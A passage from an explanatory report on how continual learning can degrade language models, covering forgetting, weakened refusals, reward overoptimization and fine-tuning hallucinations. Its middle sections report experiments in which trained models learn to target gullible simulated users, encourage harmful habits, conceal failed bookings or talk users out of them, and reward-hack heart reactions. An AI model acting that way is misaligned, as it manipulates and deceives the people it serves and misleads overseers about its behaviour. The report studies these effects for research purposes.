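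Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. A linear network does about as well, so the deep network's extra layers no longer helped. The later pairs weren't harder, because the researchers chose the pairs at random and averaged the results over 30 sequences. The step size affected when the decline began. With the largest of the three reported step sizes, the network did best on the first two tasks and then fell below the linear network. With smaller steps, it improved for a while before it declined. A developer who tested only the first few updates could therefore conclude that continued training was making the model a better learner.

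Two common training techniques made the problem worse: Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Gently pulling all the weights towards zero helped a good deal, especially when the researchers also added small random changes. Their own remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. It appeared to preserve the network's ability to learn indefinitely.

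This is strong evidence about small networks that face thousands of unrelated tasks. The ImageNet network had six layers and received about six million updates. A large language model has far more spare capacity, and its successive tasks have much more in common, so it might decline more slowly or hardly at all. Newer proposals still use the same tests. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), which controls how often each unit becomes active, builds on Dohare and colleagues' code.

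### Learning without labels

Some models adapt to new conditions without any labels, as a car's vision model might when it keeps adjusting to fog, rain and dusk. One widely used method, Tent, changes some of the model's weights to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes the model more confident about each image. This can improve accuracy at first, but the objective doesn't rule out a model that labels every image "dog" with complete certainty, because those predictions also have zero entropy.

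Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the earlier standard test. They distorted the images with effects such as blur and noise, which changed gradually over the stream. They also tested their own very simple method, RDumb, which adapts the model but resets it to its original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of images that one network classified correctly.

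| Method | Earlier, shorter test | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA appeared to work very well on the shorter test, but on the medium long stream it ended up far worse than a model that had never adapted. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original weights, as EATA does, raised accuracy on that stream from 1 to 35 per cent.

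RDumb had the best score in every column. When Press and colleagues repeated the medium stream with nine different networks, RDumb beat EATA on seven and trailed by less than half a point on the other two. On one of the nine, EATA did worse than no adaptation.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that somebody has to choose the reset interval. It offers an alternative that performs about as well without tuning. Resets work best when the model can quickly relearn what it loses. A camera can adapt to fog again within a few thousand images, but a CodeBot reset to its January weights would lose everything it had learned about a library released in March.

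### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Further training can weaken this behaviour even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues warned of this in 2023, when the usual concern was a customer fine-tuning a chatbot once for some ordinary purpose. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* quotes their warning that "benign and commonly used datasets can inadvertently degrade the safety alignment" of language models, and treats such fine-tuning as a weak form of continual learning.

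One likely reason is that ordinary data contains almost no refusals. CodeBot should comply with nearly everything programmers ask of it, so each update rewards it for complying. The few requests it should refuse may not appear in the data at all. In that case, the loss of refusals is another kind of forgetting, and the developer would need to replay examples of refusals along with old programming problems.

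A newer example suggests that a little training may be enough to undo much of what developers teach a model about following instructions and refusing requests. Chan credits the researcher Jack Morris with training GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a small collection of web text and turning it back into something like a "base" model, which only continues text. Morris did this on purpose, so the result doesn't show how fast refusals would fade by accident.

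Chan also cites evidence that fine-tuning tends to add a shallow "wrapper" around abilities a model already has, and raises this as a hopeful sign that a model's core may be hard to change. But if refusals are part of a wrapper, they may be among the easier things to lose. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that such a loss could also be missed, because an average score could stay steady while the score on a test of refusals fell sharply.

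### Replay, penalties and adapters

Many of these problems have at least partial remedies. The simplest is replay, which means mixing old data into the new training data, and even a small amount can help a lot. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) reports on models that predict the airflow around cars. They first learned from one large set of designs and then adapted to 31 new cases. Mixing in a tenth of the old cases cut the error on old designs by 16 to 21 per cent, compared with adapting without replay. Using half of the old cases cut it by 30 to 35 per cent, and using all of them cut it by 36 to 42 per cent. Choosing the old cases cleverly improved these reductions by only a percentage point or two.

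For a developer who can't keep old data, the main alternative is to penalise change. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how much the old abilities depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty preserves more of the old abilities but slows new learning. The estimates also become unreliable as the weights move, which happened within about 120 steps in Kumar and colleagues' runs.

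Kumar and colleagues instead penalise changes in the model's output. They record the original model's predictions on strings of random tokens before training, then penalise departures from those predictions during training. Although the strings are meaningless, the model's predictions on them still show whether its general behaviour has shifted. Across nine combinations of subject and model size, this kept the largest loss on any test between 0.1 and 9.1 per cent. Every rival method, including elastic weight consolidation and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, lost at least 36 per cent on some test. However, protecting skills close to the new subject still requires relevant examples.

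A developer can also leave most of the model unchanged. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a factory-inspection system with a frozen main network showed no forgetting on two standard tests, while one that relied on replay forgot a little. Chan says catastrophic forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be because of adapters, replay and the greater capacity of large models, but adds that most current solutions, including adapters, handle one round of learning and don't accumulate. SEAL's edits used LoRA and still eroded what the model had learned from earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that checks each edit for forgetting, then accepts, reduces or rejects it.

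*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the engineering company Bosch, presents a way to get the benefits of replay without storing old data. The method relies on the tendency of certain networks to partly memorise their training examples. It starts with random data points and adjusts them until, together, they account for the network's current weights. The results resemble the lost training data, and the developer mixes them with the new data for the next update. The method improved performance on public image collections, on Bosch's own data from high-volume precision machining and on a stream of data from its machines. An earlier version of the paper, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), limits the theory to networks without features such as bias terms, so it may not carry over to large language models. The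 method also raises a privacy concern, because it implies that deleting the old data doesn't remove all trace of it from the weights.

There is much less evidence about large models that go through many updates in a row. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues that found reinforcement learning does cause forgetting over a sequence of recent and varied tasks. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a music recommender that went through six rounds of online training. In each round, the system failed on only 3 to 4 per cent of the cases it had got right before training, with no clear upward trend, while its overall performance improved. However, the task stayed the same throughout, and six rounds is a short test. At its fastest rate of one update every five hours, Cursor's coding model would go through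 six updates in 30 hours and more than 1,700 in a year.

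## Experiments on learning from approval and self-assigned scores

A model can overfit to a score as well as to a dataset. Suppose CodeBot's developer trains a reward model to predict which of two answers a programmer would prefer. Longer explanations are usually better in the training examples, so the reward model gives long answers high scores. At first, CodeBot earns higher scores by explaining more, which programmers like. Later it pads every answer, and its scores keep rising even as programmers like the answers less. This illustrates Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

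### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then trained language models to earn high proxy scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

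The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between its new answers and its original ones. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ reflects how fast the proxy's errors take over. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and quality is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. A similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, fits best-of-$n$ sampling, in which software generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers chose that formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

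Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also note that simple random noise in the proxy would make quality rise more slowly than the score, but wouldn't make quality fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, such as ones so long that extra length no longer helps.

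Fresh feedback should help, because if the developer trains a new proxy $k$ times along the way, the formula gains $\beta d \ln k$. At the distance where a single proxy would peak, ten proxies in succession would give 3.3 times the improvement. This calculation assumes that each new proxy is as good as the first, and Gauthier and colleagues' work on retrained reward models gives a reason to doubt that.

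Some newer methods train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, can still decline with these methods, and that the same formula fits the results. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

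In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model was right by definition, but real users sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what a model learns from such approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion weights that had already been through safety training, separately in four settings.

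| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Claim success, ignore the failure or discourage the booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
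| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. A second copy of Llama played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

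Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling the pharmacy's medicine to pay for tickets. The trained model called this "borrowing" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing users into a "gameable" group, who approved of harmful encouragement, and a group who didn't. The model could read notes about each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with nearly everyone else. It scored highest by treating the two groups differently, because treating everyone the same would have lost approval from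 one of them.

The model also learned to target gameable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster. In another version, the model had no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so it had to rely on how each user replied. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. A chatbot's memory of its users can therefore make targeting more precise, but some targeting is possible without it.

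Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each update, which made little difference even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale. A further version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

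In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this even though its input included the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

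Standard tests would have missed the problem too. The harmful models scored about the same as the original on tests of toxic language and sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. When 2 per cent of therapy users were gameable, the scores didn't differ from the original's. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on these tests might have concluded that the remedy worked.

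The researchers found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights. But a simulation can't show how often real people would reward such replies. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users approve, and in the advice setting they arranged for harmful choices to turn out well. Real users might complain later or stop using the product. The experiment does show that models trained this way can learn to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users, if such users exist. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters.

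### Real users and heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested training on approval from real users. They used the heart reactions that people could leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot, which about one reply in a thousand received. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. All three also trained on scores for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

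| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

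The reward model tended to give low scores to justified refusals, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues write that training on hearts can preserve helpfulness and safety. That claim seems too strong for the version with the largest gain in hearts, because its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent and its safety score also fell. But the helpfulness score came from another reward model, so the actual loss to users could be larger or smaller.

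This experiment found reward hacking in a live product, but not the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. It doesn't rule out targeting, since averages over a million prompts could hide harm to a small group. It also tested only one round of training on hearts, whereas a model that keeps learning would also train on users' reactions to its own goodbyes. Developers have seen related problems in ordinary updates, including flattery by OpenAI's GPT-4o and reward hacking by Cursor's coding model.

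*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues by contrast that users' real behaviour is harder to game than a reward model's prediction of it. In a live test, training on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for training on a reward model. This supports using direct signals if watch time is the goal. But watch time doesn't measure whether users were glad to have watched more, so a recommender could still learn to favour videos that people watch but don't value.

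### A model that votes on its own answers

A model can also train without any feedback from people. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TTRL* by using majority voting. For each maths problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and software finds the most common final answer. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The model then trains on 32 of the solutions, without access to the correct answer.

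Learning from self-assigned scores can work surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, went from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, after training on the same problems without their answers. Some of the improvement in such experiments may come from a change in style. On the easiest problems in another test, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 26 to 71 per cent while its average solution shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Solutions were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may simply have finished more of them.

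Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one 60 per cent of the time. A vote among 64 solutions, with ties broken at random, then picks the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is wrong about 95 per cent of the time.

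He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe what happens next. If the winning answer has probability $p$, an update changes this to

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{cp}{cp + 1 - p}$$

where $c$ is greater than 1 and depends on the strength of the update. In the table, $c$ is 1.5 and the more common answer always wins the vote.

| Updates | Chance of the right answer, starting at 60% | Chance of the right answer, starting at 40% |
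|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The model's agreement with itself rises equally fast in both cases, so the reward does not reveal the problem in the second. As with forgetting, an average can hide the damage. If the model starts with 60 per cent accuracy on two thirds of the problems and 40 per cent on the rest, its average accuracy rises from 53 to 66 per cent, although it almost stops solving problems in the smaller group.

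When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with 40 per cent of the votes if the other 60 per cent are spread over many different mistakes. Zuo and colleagues also found that a wrong vote can still produce mostly correct rewards. In one run, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37 per cent of problems, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Most solutions were wrong in different ways, so they matched neither the right answer nor the winning one and correctly earned no reward. But whenever the vote is wrong, every solution that earns a reward is also wrong.

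He et al. proved that a model trained this way eventually always gives its initial majority answer, if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. In a related experiment, they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong.

Self-scoring can still teach a model something, because training on one problem can also change its answers to others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which its highest-scoring solutions were mostly wrong, and it began solving two other problems that it had previously got wrong. This may help explain why some of Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than a vote among the original model's answers.

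### How agreement replaces accuracy

Longer training can undo the early gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared training on majority-vote answers with training on correct answers. The two methods worked about equally well on two sets of maths problems. On a third, harder set of about 17,000 problems, they improved at a similar rate at first, but the model trained on majority votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

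As the self-trained model's accuracy collapsed, its reward suddenly jumped. The model was now writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This earned a perfect score because the reward depended on how well the model's answers matched each other.

He et al. found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-assigned reward. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution led to very short solutions, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.

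A model can start getting worse at some problems well before its overall score falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during majority-vote training. Across their main comparison, the models got worse at 21.6 per cent of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7 per cent that they couldn't solve before. The gap is partly due to how learning was defined, because becoming more reliable at an already solvable problem didn't count. But the losses were large in weaker models. One with 3 billion weights got worse at 54 per cent of the problems in a test while its overall score rose from 44 to 52 per cent. A stronger model got worse at less than 1 per cent.

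Lin and colleagues suggest watching how often the winning answer to each problem changes. These changes become rare as the model settles on its answers, before accuracy visibly falls. Their method gives less weight to unstable votes, keeps some reward for common minority answers and often skips problems where the model may have settled on a mistake. In the 3-billion-weight model, the method cut the share of problems that got worse from 60 to 28 per cent.

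Shafayat and colleagues had some success with simpler remedies. A developer can stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1 per cent of the data was enough to find a good stopping point. Taking all the votes from the original model instead of the latest version also kept training stable. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse.

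Small datasets are safer too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just 30 problems, it soon gave consistent answers to each one and had little left to learn, so its accuracy levelled off without collapsing. They suspect that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving the same answer to every problem. If they are right, a CodeBot that learned from its own votes would be at particular risk, because programmers would keep sending it new problems.

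### Judges, tests and proofs

Using a separate model as the judge avoids rewarding agreement alone, but the judge has weaknesses too. The grader that gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh" is an extreme example. Karpathy told Patel that a developer can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses. He thinks they may become harder to find after several rounds of this. His anecdote is about one training run, but it fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a score can keep rising after quality has started to fall.

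A computer can check some answers without relying on a model's opinion. He and colleagues note that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Software can run a program against tests, or verify every step of a proof written in the language Lean. These checks don't become less reliable as the model improves. A model that gives every problem the same answer will fail nearly all the checks.

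Checks can also improve voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to correct the vote when a wrong answer is popular. The tool needn't be perfect. In the example where the model is right 40 per cent of the time, a check that accepted every right answer and rejected half of the wrong ones would leave 40 votes for the right answer and 30 for the wrong one.

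Checkable rewards still leave room for overfitting. A program can pass its tests by recognising the test inputs. Song and colleagues' code models got worse even when every program they were trained on had to compile. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Karpathy uses the phrase "sucking supervision through a straw" to describe how the reward for a correct final answer applies to every step that led to it, including mistakes.

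Many requests also have no answer that a computer can check. CodeBot's developer can test whether a function sorts a list, but no such test exists for role-play, relationship support or companionship, where training on hearts increased approval the most.

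## Experiments on learning new facts and storing false ones

Training a model on true statements can make it say more false things. Suppose CodeBot's developer trains it on an error-free manual for a new library. CodeBot learns the new library but starts making mistakes about older ones it used to describe correctly. Checking the manual for errors wouldn't have prevented this.

### Known and unknown facts

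Much of the research on this problem builds on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues. To find out which facts their model could already recall, they asked it a question about each fact many times, with a different handful of worked examples each time. They classed a fact as highly known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, with two grades in between. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested how well it answered other questions from memory.

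The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. But as it learned them, its wrong answers to other questions increased roughly linearly. Stopping the training early reduced the harm, because by then the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" also helped.

In this research, a hallucination is usually a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before the extra training. This is a kind of forgetting, but users can't easily notice it because the model still gives an answer, such as the name of the wrong city.

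Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in three others. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. During the first pass or two through the training data, the model mostly learned the question format, and its score on the test facts reached 93 per cent. Then it started to learn the unknown facts, and the score fell by about 15 points.

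They also tried training only some of the model's layers. Attention layers carry information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word's information separately.

| Weights trained | Training data | New facts learned | Old test facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| All | Known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | Known and unknown facts | 94.1% | 78.2% |
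| Attention layers | Known and unknown facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |

The first row shows that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the loss. The approach in the last row is useful to a developer who wants to change how a model answers without teaching it anything new, but CodeBot would never learn the new library that way.

### Habit, capacity or interference

One popular explanation is that this process trains a model to answer beyond its knowledge. When a model has no information about a place, the honest response is "I don't know", but the training example teaches it to name a country. After thousands of such examples, it may name a country even when it has no basis for one. The success of the "I don't know" labels fits this explanation.

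There are at least two competing explanations. The model might have limited room for facts, so new ones push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

Kaplan and colleagues compared all three possible causes by teaching a model the countries of invented places. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds of name train the model to answer questions about places that were not in its earlier training data, and both give it the same number of facts to store. If habit or capacity were the main cause, both kinds should do similar damage.

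With a million invented places, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had city-like names, and by at most 4 when they had identifiers. The researchers also tested names in which random characters replaced one or two of the pieces. With 10,000 places of each kind, accuracy fell more when the model's internal representations of the invented places were more similar to those of real cities.

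| Invented places | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each name acts as a key to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by

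$$\Delta s = \eta \, a \, \rho$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $a$ depends on the answers and $\rho$ is the overlap between the two keys. If enough of these changes add up, "Greece" overtakes "Italy". In the full version, forgetting rises with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap. Taken literally, the similarities in the table would make a million identifiers more harmful than 10,000 city-like names, and the experiment found the reverse. The researchers claim only that their account predicts which conditions do more damage, not how much.

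This is good evidence that interference causes most of the damage to facts the model already knew. It is less informative about the answering habit, because the model could originally answer every test question, and the habit should matter most for questions it could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers in their unfamiliar training examples. Interference and the answering habit may therefore explain different errors.

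To examine what similarity means here, Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained a model on facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on questions about some of those people or about the remaining 1,000. When all the fine-tuning questions of one kind, such as those about universities, concerned people missing from the first round of training, the model's accuracy on that kind of question fell by more than half, even for people who had been included. It also got worse at other kinds of question.

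The damage spread mainly through shared wording. Training the model on reasoning problems about unfamiliar people lowered its accuracy on the same problems about familiar people by about 26 per cent. Accuracy fell by 17 per cent on problems with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7 per cent on problems with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues describe their effect as semantic, but their city-like names shared pieces with real names, so the two results don't really conflict.

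Dang and colleagues also found that, after learning about unfamiliar people, the model paid less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. That would explain why wording matters so much, since a model that barely uses the name will give similar answers to all questions that begin "What major did".

### Learning a fact without losing others

The mix of new and familiar facts matters as well as the amount. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, a few new facts did much more harm when the model saw no familiar examples of the same kind, as could happen with a manual for a new library. Ending the training with familiar facts repaired much of the damage. When they made up the last 20 per cent of the data, the model did nearly as well as one trained only on familiar facts. The same data in random order worked less well.

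Kaplan and colleagues had similar success with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a frozen copy, and then taught it the new facts while penalising any departure from the copy's probabilities. This cut the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new ones. With 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, self-distillation cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Penalising changes to the weights worked much less well, as Kumar and colleagues also found when trying to preserve a model's other skills.

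Using a small adapter doesn't by itself stop a model from forgetting old facts. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), Pletenev and colleagues trained adapters on up to 500 unknown facts, and the adapters learned at least 97 per cent of them. But the adapted model also forgot some facts it had been completely sure of, so 500 facts can fit in an adapter without being safe to add. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) points out that such counts depend on what the facts look like. In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with several alternatives, including adapters of different sizes. Self-distillation ended with a score of 91 per cent on old facts, while the alternatives all scored between 78 and 84 per cent.

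Learning even a single text can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues call this "priming" in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). For example, if CodeBot read about one project that stores dates as colours, it might start to mention colours when asked about dates in other projects. Priming differs from forgetting because the model has learned the text but applies it too widely.

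The researchers wrote or collected 1,320 varied texts and tested a model on unrelated prompts before and after it learned from them. They could predict how much priming a text would cause from the probability the model gave the text's key words before training, so a developer could flag risky texts in advance. They also found two ways to reduce priming by 50 to 95 per cent while the model still learned the text. One rewrites the text so that it leads up to the surprising word in smaller steps. The other discards some of the changes the text would make to the weights.

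### Replacing what is out of date

A model that learns a new fact also has to stop using the old one. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) introduces ImprintBench, a set of tests built from news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories. Its questions test six abilities. CodeBot would need them if version 3 of a library renamed the function `load` to `open_file`.

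| Ability | What CodeBot would have to do |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | State the new name |
| Updating | Stop recommending `load` |
| Resolving references | Understand "the function they renamed in version 3" |
| Combining facts | Use `open_file` correctly with functions it already knew |
| Noticing relevance | Use the new name when the programmer doesn't mention the change |
| Recognising gaps | Admit that it doesn't know what version 4 changes |

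Systems that retrieve documents and systems that update their weights shared some failures on these tests. *RAG or Learning?*, which uses dated evidence about real events, also found that most existing methods struggled, with problems that included forgetting and mixing up what was true at different times. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged, but a system that finds both the January and March versions of a manual still has to work out which one applies.

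### Rewarding guesses

Recognising a gap is particularly hard to teach if a model's score gives it no credit for doing so. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with even a 5 per cent chance of being right then has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, a guess is worth

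$$p - c(1-p)$$

With a cost of three points, guessing pays only if the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucination persists partly because common tests reward guessing but not abstaining. An online learner could hallucinate more if it used the same kind of score for every update. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that models can memorize their own hallucinations even when the final answer is correct.

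Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rewarding the right answer also reinforces any false statement in that reasoning, as Karpathy complained. In Atmakuru and Goyal's illustration, a model says Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers correctly, and the update reinforces the false statement along with the answer.

The researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two collections, one about particular articles and stories and one about general knowledge. Another model picked out false statements in the models' reasoning, finding them in 27 to 55 per cent of sentences. The researchers turned these statements into multiple-choice questions and checked how often each model chose its own false statement before and after the relevant update.

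After training, the models chose false statements from successful attempts 4.83 percentage points more often. The rise was only 0.17 points for false statements they had made about questions outside the training set. The models were just as likely to retain statements they had retracted, and the difference was at most 0.18 points for any model. A second pass through the training data didn't generally remove the false statements, and a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the effect by only about half a point.

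The effect was stronger for harder questions, probably because of how the training method assigns credit. It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, the usual formula gives each successful one a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6, compared with about 0.4 for each success when seven succeed. Training therefore reinforces any false statement in the lone success about seven times as strongly as it would if seven attempts had succeeded.

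The other options on the multiple-choice test were usually false too, so the five-point rise shows that a model came to prefer its own mistake to somebody else's. It doesn't show that the model preferred its mistake to the truth, or that it would state the mistake five points more often in conversation. But when the researchers offered "none of the above", the models chose it about 7 points less often after the update, so they had become less likely to reject their own false statements. Similarly, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues' model gave higher probabilities to its own text after training on it.

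### A false answer that returns as a source

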